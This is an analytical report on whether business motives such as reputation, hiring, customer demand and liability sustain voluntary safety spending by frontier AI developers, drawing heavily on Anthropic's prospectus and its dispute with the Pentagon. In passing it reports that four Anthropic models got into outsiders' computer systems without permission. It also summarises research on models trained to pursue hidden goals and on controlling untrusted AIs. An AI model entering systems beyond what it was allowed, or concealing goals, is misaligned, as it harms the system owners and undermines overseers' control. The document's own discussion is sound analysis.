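# Whether business motives sustain voluntary safety spending by AI developers

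## Voluntary safety work and the business reasons for paying for it

The developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, put money, computing power and staff time into safety work that no law or contract requires. This voluntary safety spending is partly self-interested, because a reputation for caution may help a developer win customers and hire and keep researchers. If that reputation became less valuable, developers might cut some of the spending. How much they cut would depend partly on how hard they must compete for the people who build their models.

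### What counts as voluntary

The most familiar example of voluntary safety work is alignment research, which looks for ways to make models reliably do what people intend. Developers also test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, and the results can change what they ship. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

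A developer may also delay a release to test for longer, which costs little in wages but perhaps a great deal in lost sales. It may also let outsiders check its work. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company, regardless of what its rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market prospectus to mean that it will slow its work further only if the whole industry does too.

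Spending on a safety practice stops being voluntary once the law requires the practice, even if the developer's budget stays the same. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write some practices into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risk as their models grow more capable. Spending above the legal minimum still counts as voluntary, and so does spending to keep a public promise that the developer remains free to withdraw.

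Customers pay for some voluntary safety work through the price of the product. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will pay more for one that does not invent interest rates. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the same model could help someone grow a pathogen. Such a study is unpaid safety work, meaning the part of voluntary safety spending that customers do not pay for because its benefits go mainly to the public. Developers are most likely to cut this part if a good reputation becomes less valuable to them.

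### Why a developer would pay

A developer's reputational return is what it gains from customers, investors, governments and the public because they see it as safe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports what may be an example. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This is weak evidence, because it covers only a few days and publicity alone might have caused much of the rise.

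The talent return is a separate return, consisting of what a developer saves or gains in hiring and keeping staff because it does safety work. It exists only if some workers are safety-motivated, meaning that their choice of employer depends partly on how employers handle AI risk. Such workers may accept lower pay (a pay discount) to work for an employer whose conduct they approve of.

Recruitment is the more visible business reason. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, saw the move as a sign that a safety record might become an important factor in hiring. But Leike was a safety researcher, so his move is weak evidence of how an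 engineer who makes models faster would choose an employer. Anthropic does use safety to recruit, and its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists a "race to the top on safety" among the company's values.

Safety work that employees value can lower a developer's quit rate, the share of staff who leave in a year. Workers weigh their job against the best one they could get elsewhere, so an employer that does such work can keep some people whom a rival would otherwise lure away with higher pay. Retaining staff probably takes more substantive safety work than recruiting them, because a researcher on the payroll can see who gets the computing power, while an applicant sees the published framework and the blog posts.

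Customer demand and fear of lawsuits can produce the same spending. When a model proves unreliable, buyers complain and the developer rushes to fix it, as it would even if nobody admired the company. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It is hard to say how strong the fear of lawsuits should be. Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing liability law can handle AI, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a design choice and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build on its models and the users.

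AI developers share the risk of new regulation, so each has a reason to leave the expense of safety work to the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes passages in which Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping new rules for all of them. A careful developer therefore protects its rivals as well as itself, but a careless rival can still ruin its reputation.

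Founders' convictions are another possible reason for voluntary safety spending. Anthropic's founders call their company "deeply values-driven" in their letter to investors, but such claims are common in founders' letters, and the company's voting rules are better evidence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote. The founders could therefore resist shareholders who wanted less safety work, but this doesn't show that they would, and Mowshowitz finds that the company plays down its willingness to bear real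 costs for safety.

### Three accounts of corporate good conduct

Economists studied this mix of motives long before AI companies existed. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Bénabou and Tirole (2010) start from a standard definition of corporate social responsibility as sacrificing profit in the social interest beyond what the law and a firm's contracts require. They then distinguish three explanations for it, and in two of them the firm sacrifices no long-run profit.

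The first explanation is that responsible conduct raises long-run profit. Managers whose pay and jobs depend on recent results may skimp on safety, which raises profit this year but leaves the firm with lawsuits, boycotts and clean-up costs later. A firm that betrays its workers' trust may also find it harder to attract motivated people. Bénabou and Tirole include less benign strategies in this explanation, such as acting responsibly to placate regulators and escape strict supervision, or pressing for rules that hurt competitors more than the firm itself. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of something similar, working to weaken safety bills in California and New York while keeping up an image of support for strong oversight. This is a critic's accusation, and it shows that a developer's public statements are weak evidence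 of its motives.

A firm can also give on behalf of its stakeholders. Some investors will accept a lower yield, some customers a higher price and some employees a lower wage if the firm does good with the difference. Because they bear the cost, the firm's own profit need not suffer. Bénabou and Tirole ask why these stakeholders do not give the money to a charity themselves, and answer in part that the good deed is often refraining from harm, which no outsider can do for the firm. This fits AI rather well, because a worried engineer can donate to a research institute but only the developer can hold back its own model.

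In the remaining account, insiders choose the giving. Managers or directors spend the firm's money on causes they personally care about, which lowers profit. If investors want only the highest return, managers can do this on a large scale only when investors cannot easily remove them. Anthropic's founder share gives managers that protection.

Profit figures do not tell the accounts apart. Long-run profit and giving on behalf of stakeholders both predict that responsible firms earn more, and giving by insiders predicts that they earn less. The studies that Bénabou and Tirole review find either no relation or a slightly positive one. Most firms probably mix the motives, and rich firms may behave well because they can afford to. A fall in the reputational return would be more revealing, because there the predictions come apart. (Bénabou and Tirole do not work through this case; what follows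 applies their reasoning to it.)

If safety work starts to bring less reputational benefit, a developer motivated by long-run profit cuts the work that only reputation justified and keeps the work that still prevents lawsuits, accidents and costly departures. To use invented figures, suppose the last dollar of safety spending returns 40 cents through reputation, 35 cents through easier hiring and fewer departures, and 25 cents through avoided lawsuits and accidents, so the developer just breaks even on it. If the reputational return halves, that dollar returns only 80 cents, and the developer cuts its least profitable safety work until the last dollar breaks even again. The size of the cut depends on how much more the earlier dollars return.

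If the developer funds safety work on behalf of stakeholders, whether the work continues depends on which stakeholders have lost interest. Customers and investors might stop caring while staff still do, and then the work that staff value would survive. But Bénabou and Tirole stress that people do good partly to look good to others and to themselves, so some of the staff's apparent devotion to safety may be pleasure in working for an admired company, and that pleasure would fade along with the admiration. They also point to free riding. People may accept slightly lower pay to feel good about their employer, but they will sacrifice only so much, since each worker bears the full cost of the sacrifice and changes the result very little.

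Insiders who fund safety work out of conviction have no direct reason to stop. In the hypothetical example, founders who valued the work for its own sake at an extra 20 cents per dollar spent would keep that dollar in the budget, though they too would cut anything they had added beyond it. Their spending is at risk if they lose control of the company or run short of money.

Heavy advertising of a policy suggests that managers are serving an audience, while keeping it confidential suggests that they believe in it. Bénabou and Tirole warn that people who care about their image put more effort into what others can see. For example, a hybrid car brings its owner more prestige than loft insulation, even where the insulation does more good. If the same is true of AI developers, then when safety work does less for their reputation, they are likely to cut published frameworks and showpiece research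 before they cut tests that outsiders never hear about.

### Does competition raise safety spending or wear it down?

Anthropic argues that competition can increase voluntary safety spending. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, its statement of purpose and values, describes a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and adds that "the market agrees". The idea is that when one developer shows that a safe product can also be a leading one, customers come to expect both, and rivals have to follow.

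Business motives do produce some voluntary safety work. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that when customers object to an untrustworthy model and one developer fixes the problem, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. But the post argues that pressure to be safer falls well short of ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that the wider industry may not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list even unlikely risks in these documents, though, so any single item is weak evidence.

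A successful race to the top would also remove the reputational advantage that motivated the leader to start it. Bénabou and Tirole observe that credit for good conduct is relative, and that when everyone behaves well no one gets credit for it. Any developer that dropped out would still face stigma. That might be enough to maintain standards, but it would give developers no reason to do more than match the others.

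Critics of the companies often argue that only developers that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Few besides giant technology companies and very large investors can supply that much, and they have little reason to fund a model that its developer might decline to release out of concern for the public. A developer that wants to put safety first must therefore behave like one that does not, or lose the money to a rival. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for the race because they did not push to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

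The argument depends on how much leverage investors have. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, which, together with the founders' votes, seems to give the company a fair amount of freedom from its investors. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and will need more. Even if the argument is right, it counts only against giving that insiders choose. A company run purely for profit would still pay for safety work that earns back its cost through its effect on reputation or staffing.

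Bengio and colleagues take the more conventional economic view that this is a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on people who neither make nor buy the product, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Companies also have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one. On this view, developers spend too little on safety even when a good reputation is very profitable. The account does not imply that they would spend nothing. How far spending would fall if reputation became less profitable depends on the size of the returns, which the account leaves open.

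The first step in judging whether voluntary safety spending would last is to measure it and identify the part that customers do not already pay for. The next is to estimate how much a reputation for safety earns and how that could shrink, using other industries as a guide. The estimate should also include the value of safety work in hiring and keeping staff, and how competition for researchers changes that value. It should then be checked against what developers did when their safety promises became expensive, and whether they changed course when staff objected or resigned.

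## Measuring safety spending and finding the part customers do not pay for

Outsiders can gauge a developer's voluntary safety spending by its safety budget, staff, computing use, published papers and grades from outside groups. These measures can conflict, because a developer might double its safety budget in a year when the rest of its budget quadruples, so that safety spending rises but its share of the total falls. The measures also don't separate work that customers pay for from work that they don't. For example, a developer might publish dozens of safety papers that mainly help it sell a better chatbot.

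### Budgets and Anthropic's prospectus

A safety budget in dollars would be the most direct measure. Anthropic's prospectus might include one, since a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish its accounts. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $693 million. The newspaper's summary gives no figure for safety, and US accounting rules do not require one. A company can count the salaries of people who study deceptive models and of people who make models faster together as research and development.

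Anthropic marks the filing of 26 October as preliminary and leaves the share price blank. Mowshowitz expects the next amendment to add the price and the third-quarter results. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) gives 16 November as the reported date of the share sale. If any version reports safety spending separately, the figure will most likely be in the notes that break down Anthropic's operating expenses.

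Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of what the company can afford. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge on financial instruments that can convert into shares. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin at 11%, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Spending an extra $180 million in a quarter on safety work that customers don't pay for would use up about a tenth of that profit.

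A few items in the prospectus give some idea of what safety costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes the economy and society. This is about 1.2% of half a year's revenue, and less if Anthropic spreads it over several years. Whether it counts as safety spending depends on how broadly one defines harm. Research on jobs may help governments prepare for disruption, but it does nothing to stop a model from misbehaving. It also gives Anthropic a friendly reason to talk to the officials who might regulate it.

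Other costs would not appear in a safety budget. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The company also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models got into outsiders' computer systems without permission. Suppose the delayed model would have raised revenue by 5% (an invented figure). At the third quarter's rate of about $5.6 billion a month, a month's delay would cost about $280 million in sales, more than the commitment to economic research.

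Turning away customers may be more expensive still. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of roughly $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic would lose some of this money if it caught them sooner, though it would also save the computing power they use. Some of these customers may have broken a commercial term without endangering anyone. Even so, stricter enforcement could easily cost more than a large research programme, and the cost would not appear in the research budget.

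### Staff, computing power and outside grades

Counting safety staff avoids the accounting problem but requires deciding who counts. A moderator who bans spammers, an engineer who protects customers' data and a researcher who checks whether a model deceives its testers could all work in the same safety department. If a developer moves 50 moderators into a safety department of 100, its safety headcount rises by half even though everyone does the same work as before. A change in the size of one team with a fixed job is therefore better evidence than a company-wide total. Headcount also doesn't measure the resources staff have. Experiments on frontier models take a great deal of computing power, and ten researchers with plenty of it may achieve more than thirty who have to wait for it.

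The share of computing power that goes to safety fills that gap, but a share can mislead when the total is growing fast. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. If safety work had taken 4% of the earlier sum and 2% of the later one, both hypothetical figures, its share would have halved while the amount nearly doubled, from $93 million to $179 million. The amount is the better guide to how much research gets done, while the share better shows whether safety work is keeping pace with the models. The total used to calculate the share also matters. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%, for instance, covered only the computing power it had secured by then.

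Developers can inflate this measure too. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also teach it to follow ordinary instructions, and the developer decides which budget to charge.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index measures developers' conduct rather than their resources. A panel of outside experts grades them on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and openness. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no developer got above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that could outmatch people.

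These grades are useful for ranking developers, but they do not measure how much each one spends on safety. A company can improve its marks for openness at almost no cost by publishing a policy it already follows. Bénabou and Tirole's work on image would suggest that a developer that wants credit for safety has reason to start with whatever the graders can see. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its choice of what to grade reflects a view of which risks matter most. A developer that spent heavily on making chatbots more accurate could still get poor grades, which might be the right result if the aim is to identify safety work that customers do not pay for.

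### Eighty papers from three developers

Published safety papers are easier to count than dollars spent on safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the technical safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took papers from the companies' websites and papers whose first author worked at one of the three, and kept those relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents. They sorted the remaining 80 papers by the approach each fitted best. They then asked whether work on each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful.

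The count is more than two years old, so it is best read as a record of where business incentives seemed to lie at the time. In the table, a "misaligned" model is one inclined to act against its developer's wishes.

| Approach | Papers | Business incentive, according to Delaney and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers) | 31 | Strong for methods that are ready to use, which make chatbots more helpful and less offensive; weaker for speculative ones |
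| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal workings) | 19 | Impresses technical recruits more than customers; could help with rules on explaining decisions and with model design |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on strange or hostile inputs) | 10 | Strong, because it prevents embarrassing failures and opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | Supports claims of safety and helps satisfy regulators |
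| Power-seeking tendencies (whether models try to gain resources or influence) | 3 | Weak while the danger lies in the future; some remedies would make models less useful |
| Honest AI (models that report what they believe) | 3 | Strong, because customers value reliable answers, though some methods remain very theoretical |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods, such as systems with proofs of safety) | 2 | Weak, because it is a long-term bet with little use in current products |
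| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Moderate, through privacy law and avoided scandals |
| Model organisms of misalignment (building models that misbehave in order to study them) | 1 | Weak, because results may alarm the public and encourage regulation |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Mixed, because customers want agents that cooperate but blame for failures is unclear |
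| Controlling untrusted AIs (limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do) | 0 | Weak publicity value, but could let companies deploy models more widely |

The four most popular approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, and Delaney and colleagues mostly saw no reason for companies to lose interest in them. They expected incentives to stay weak for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which together had three papers. Model organism research is the most awkward of these for a company. If its own researchers show that its kind of product can learn to deceive people, a court may later find it easier to call the company negligent, so a purely self-interested developer might prefer not to find out.

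The largest group in the table also shows how product work can inflate a measure of safety. Researchers originally developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful, and a company that cared only about sales would use it today. However, the 31 papers in this group include work on methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judge decides. Debate had little product value at the time, so excluding the whole group, which would leave 49 papers, would be too strict. The number of papers that did more than improve the product is therefore probably below 80, but finding the exact number would require reading each paper.

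Counting papers can also understate the work. Companies may keep robustness research secret so that attackers cannot learn from it, or withhold a useful technique from rivals. The search also missed some published work. Google DeepMind had built a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the papers fell outside the search criteria, and the count for multi-agent safety was zero. Delaney and colleagues corrected an earlier version of the study because a fault in their code had excluded relevant papers. A count also gives a short paper the same weight as one that took twenty people a year.

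A count also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to design safety evaluations that its own models will pass. Paying an outside firm to design them only partly solves the problem, since the firm may want to be hired again. A developer could therefore publish more evaluations every year while learning less from each.

Incentives did not explain everything. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the company's values and history. They left such values out of their analysis, partly because they thought developers might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

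Developers have since published work on at least two of the approaches with weak incentives, model organisms and multi-agent safety. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it, and three did (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Delaney and colleagues had expected that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered model organisms, might continue this work despite generally weak incentives. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes ways to manage the risks of large groups of interacting AI agents. Delaney and colleagues had noted that the company was already doing relevant work on multi-agent problems. The two papers don't show how much either company spends, but they do show that weak incentives have not stopped the work altogether.

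### How much safety customers will buy

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety a profit-seeking developer would supply if its only reason were that customers pay more for a safer model. In the paper's mathematical model, one developer, the provider, sells access to its AI to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay something to prevent it. The provider suffers no direct harm to its own reputation.

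The provider moves first, choosing how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for access. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add using its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce. The provider and the firms all anticipate the later steps, so the provider considers the fees it will be able to charge when it sets its spending.

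A firm's cost for each unit that it produces is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind the AI that the firm uses. The provider's data count for less than the firm's own, because they fit the firm's business less closely. The term a is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model. The size of b determines how much the firm loses because the training is imperfect, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that loss.

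Suppose that b is 1 and β is 0.5. With 100 units of effective data, the safety cost b/n^β is 0.10, and with 400 units it is 0.05. Halving it again, to 0.025, takes 1,600 units. The first 300 extra units therefore save 0.05, while the next 1,200 save only half as much. (Tsoy's further results assume that b is small, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.)

A firm that adds its own training stops when the next unit of data would cost more than it saves. Tsoy shows that, other things being equal, the amount of data at that point is proportional to b^(1/(1+β)). The rough estimates that follow use this formula but are not Tsoy's. Much of b may consist of damage to the firm's reputation. If the public became more forgiving of chatbot errors and b halved, the firm would aim for about 63% as much safety data as before with β at 0.5, 53% with β at 0.1, and 71% with β at 1. If reputational damage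 made up only half of b and fell by half, b would fall by a quarter, and the target would fall by about 17% with β at 0.5.

So even the safety work that customers pay for depends partly on reputation, though the customers' rather than the developer's. The cut is smaller than the fall in b because earlier data are worth more than the last data added. The 63% figure follows from an assumed value of β and applies only where the firms do the final part of the training themselves, so it is not a forecast.

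The provider may still spend too little, even by the narrow standard of maximising its own and the firms' combined profits. It pays the whole cost of its safety training but gets back only part of the benefit through fees. For example, suppose another dollar of training would be worth $1.50 to the firms, and the provider can bargain for half of that. It would get back only 75 cents, so it would not do the training, although it and the firms together would have gained 50 cents. The firms would be willing to cover the provider's 25-cent loss between them. But each firm bargains separately, after the provider has decided what to spend, so they don't reach an agreement to share the cost.

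In Tsoy's model, the provider also invests less when firms pay by use than when they pay a flat subscription. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. Having many customers leads the provider to invest more, because one round of training benefits all of them. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much that the firms add no investment of their own.

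Competing firms that buy from an AI developer tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because a firm that lowers its accident costs can take sales from its rivals. This is a modest version of the race to the top that Anthropic describes, but it occurs among the developer's customers. Competition can also reduce these firms' profits so much that they invest less in safety. Tsoy suggests that adding rival providers would lower providers' fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided that switching between them is costly. This extension is only a sketch, and it assumes that the provider has no reputation of its own to protect.

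Liability does not necessarily increase safety spending. If a regulator shifted part of the firms' existing liability onto the provider, the provider would raise its fees to recover the cost, and safety spending would stay the same. New liability would give the provider and the firms more reason to prevent accidents, but it would also make the whole business less profitable. Tsoy finds that new liability raises safety spending when training can prevent most of the added cost, but may reduce it otherwise.

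Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. The formula suits small, frequent errors such as toxic replies, where a developer can collect more examples and expect the error rate to fall fairly predictably. Developers have no comparable supply of examples of AI helping to start a pandemic. Most of the victims would also have no contract with the developer or with the firms that use its AI, so they would pay no fee that could fund their protection. A developer that followed Tsoy's model exactly would have no reason to test for such dangers unless an accident threatened its customers' profits.

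### A rule for sorting the work

Since almost any team can call its work safety, it is better to sort the work by what the developer would have done for its customers anyway. The sorting takes three steps:

1. Leave out whatever a law, a regulator or a contract requires.
2. Estimate how much the developer would spend on the remaining work if revenue from customers were its only reason, and count that amount as paid.
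3. Count the rest as unpaid.

Suppose a developer spends $10 million on making its model resist manipulation, when $7 million would have satisfied its business customers. Then $7 million is paid safety work and $3 million is unpaid, whichever department does it. Most work on human feedback is paid. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are almost entirely unpaid, unless the law requires them.

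Some of Anthropic's recent decisions are harder to classify. The month's delay to improve security protected trade secrets, as any company would want to, but it may also have kept a dangerous model away from criminals. Only the part of the delay that went beyond protecting the business counts as safety spending that customers do not pay for. Blocking customers who misuse the model mostly belongs in that category because it gives up revenue, except where the misuse would have driven other customers away. The prospectus also discloses that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, formally demanded information in October about the safety of Anthropic's products. Any spending on the response is compulsory.

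Safety work that customers do not pay for may still be profitable. It can attract recruits, impress a government or prevent a lawsuit by someone who never bought the product. But no customer will complain when the developer stops doing it.

The second step is the hardest because it requires estimating what a company would have done in circumstances that outsiders cannot observe. But if rivals with little reputation for safety do the same work without any legal pressure, customers are probably paying for it. For example, if every developer trains its models on human feedback but only one or two build deceptive models in order to study them, customers are probably paying for the training but not for the study of deception.

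## What a reputation for safety earns, and why the return can shrink

Safety work earns a developer a good reputation only if people can see it and a careless rival would find it expensive to copy. Economists call conduct that meets both conditions a signal. A published promise to be careful is a weak signal, because a careless developer can publish the same one for almost nothing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns an extra $100 million a year when people believe it is careful. Letting outside testers examine every model before release costs a careful developer $20 million a year, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless developer $150 million a year, because the testers keep finding faults that it must fix before it can sell anything. Only the careful developer lets them in, so customers can take the testers' presence as evidence of care. If the reputation were worth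 $200 million a year, both developers would let the testers in. The models would be safer, but customers could no longer tell the two companies apart by whether they use outside testers.

In this example, the value of the reputation could fall from $100 million to $25 million without changing what the careful developer does, but if it fell further to $15 million, the developer would stop testing altogether. Some safety work is all or nothing in this way, so a modest drop in the reputational return could end one practice without affecting another.

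### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon barred contractors from using its products in defence work.

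Anthropic's refusal was a strong signal because it was public and because a developer that did not care about these uses would have had little reason to give up the contract and anger the president. OpenAI took over the work in a deal worth up to $200 million, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. OpenAI claimed to have secured the safeguards that Anthropic wanted, according to 9to5Mac, but many of its users were angry anyway. They may have doubted the claim, since OpenAI gave up nothing by making it, or simply disliked the deal.

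### The public and business customers

The public reacted quickly. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. US users uninstalled ChatGPT on 28 February at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, roughly doubling over the two days. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics had assumed.

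The surge looks smaller relative to the market. Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, and that ChatGPT's daily US users had fallen only 2% from a week earlier. Claude had also been climbing in Apple's US store before the dispute came to a head, from 131st at the end of January to the top 20 for much of February, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026).

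Some of the new users may have cared more about politics than about safety. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost the contract. Download figures don't show how many people admired the company's limits on surveillance and how many wanted to annoy the president.

By June, a much-publicised refusal had still not made Claude the most trusted AI assistant among people who had only heard of it. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Of those who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini. Among Claude's own users, the figure was 76%. Zou, who works for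 the software company Profound, concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it rather than through its reputation. But part of the gap between users and non-users probably exists because people who already trust a company are more likely to install its app.

In the same survey, users choosing between hypothetical subscriptions valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. The survey did not measure what they would pay for safety work that mostly benefits other people.

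Business customers matter more to Anthropic's revenue than individual users do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that safe models sell because companies want AI they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Public goodwill may also help win business customers indirectly. In its prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it.

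The best measure of how businesses reacted to the dispute comes from Ramp, an expense-management company that can see which AI services its business customers pay for. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March, the month of the formal designation. In April it reached 34.4%, passing OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The dispute did not stop Anthropic from gaining business customers, but it is much less clear that the dispute brought any in. Anthropic's gain in February had already been a record, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes only that businesses "shrugged off" the government's threat.

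Product quality is the more likely explanation for the growth. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. A reputation for safety should help with every kind of task, so a lead concentrated in coding suggests that buyers like how Claude codes.

Anthropic's lawyer told a judge that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about continuing to work with it, and that a financial services firm had paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said in a court filing that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports. Anthropic was asking for urgent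 relief, so it had reason to emphasise the worst case. In its prospectus, Anthropic still says only that it "may experience material revenue losses".

The company's growth makes a loss of that size hard to detect. By Mowshowitz's figures, revenue in the third quarter was 45%, or about $5 billion, higher than in the second. The total doesn't show whether revenue would have risen by, say, $6 billion or $4 billion without the dispute.

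Customers can also leave quickly for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many have made no multiyear commitment. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's third-quarter growth disappointing and blames it mainly on unpopular Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Yet the quarter included September, when public concern about AI risk was rising and a reputation for caution should have been unusually valuable.

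### Investors and governments

Investors appear to value safety mainly as protection against accidents. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that misbehaving models could bring lawsuits, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. But he also advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would delay products or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models. An investor following this advice would welcome a test that prevents an embarrassing accident but worry about one that holds back a profitable release.

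Anthropic's valuation rose during the dispute, from about $300 billion in a late 2025 funding round to $965 billion in its most recent one. This shows that investors were willing to tolerate a fight with the government, but not that they paid extra for the company's principles, since its revenue was growing extraordinarily fast. The wording of the prospectus is more revealing, because Anthropic chose it to appeal to investors. Mowshowitz says the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. If Anthropic expected shareholders to pay more for costly restraint, it would probably have emphasized that restraint more.

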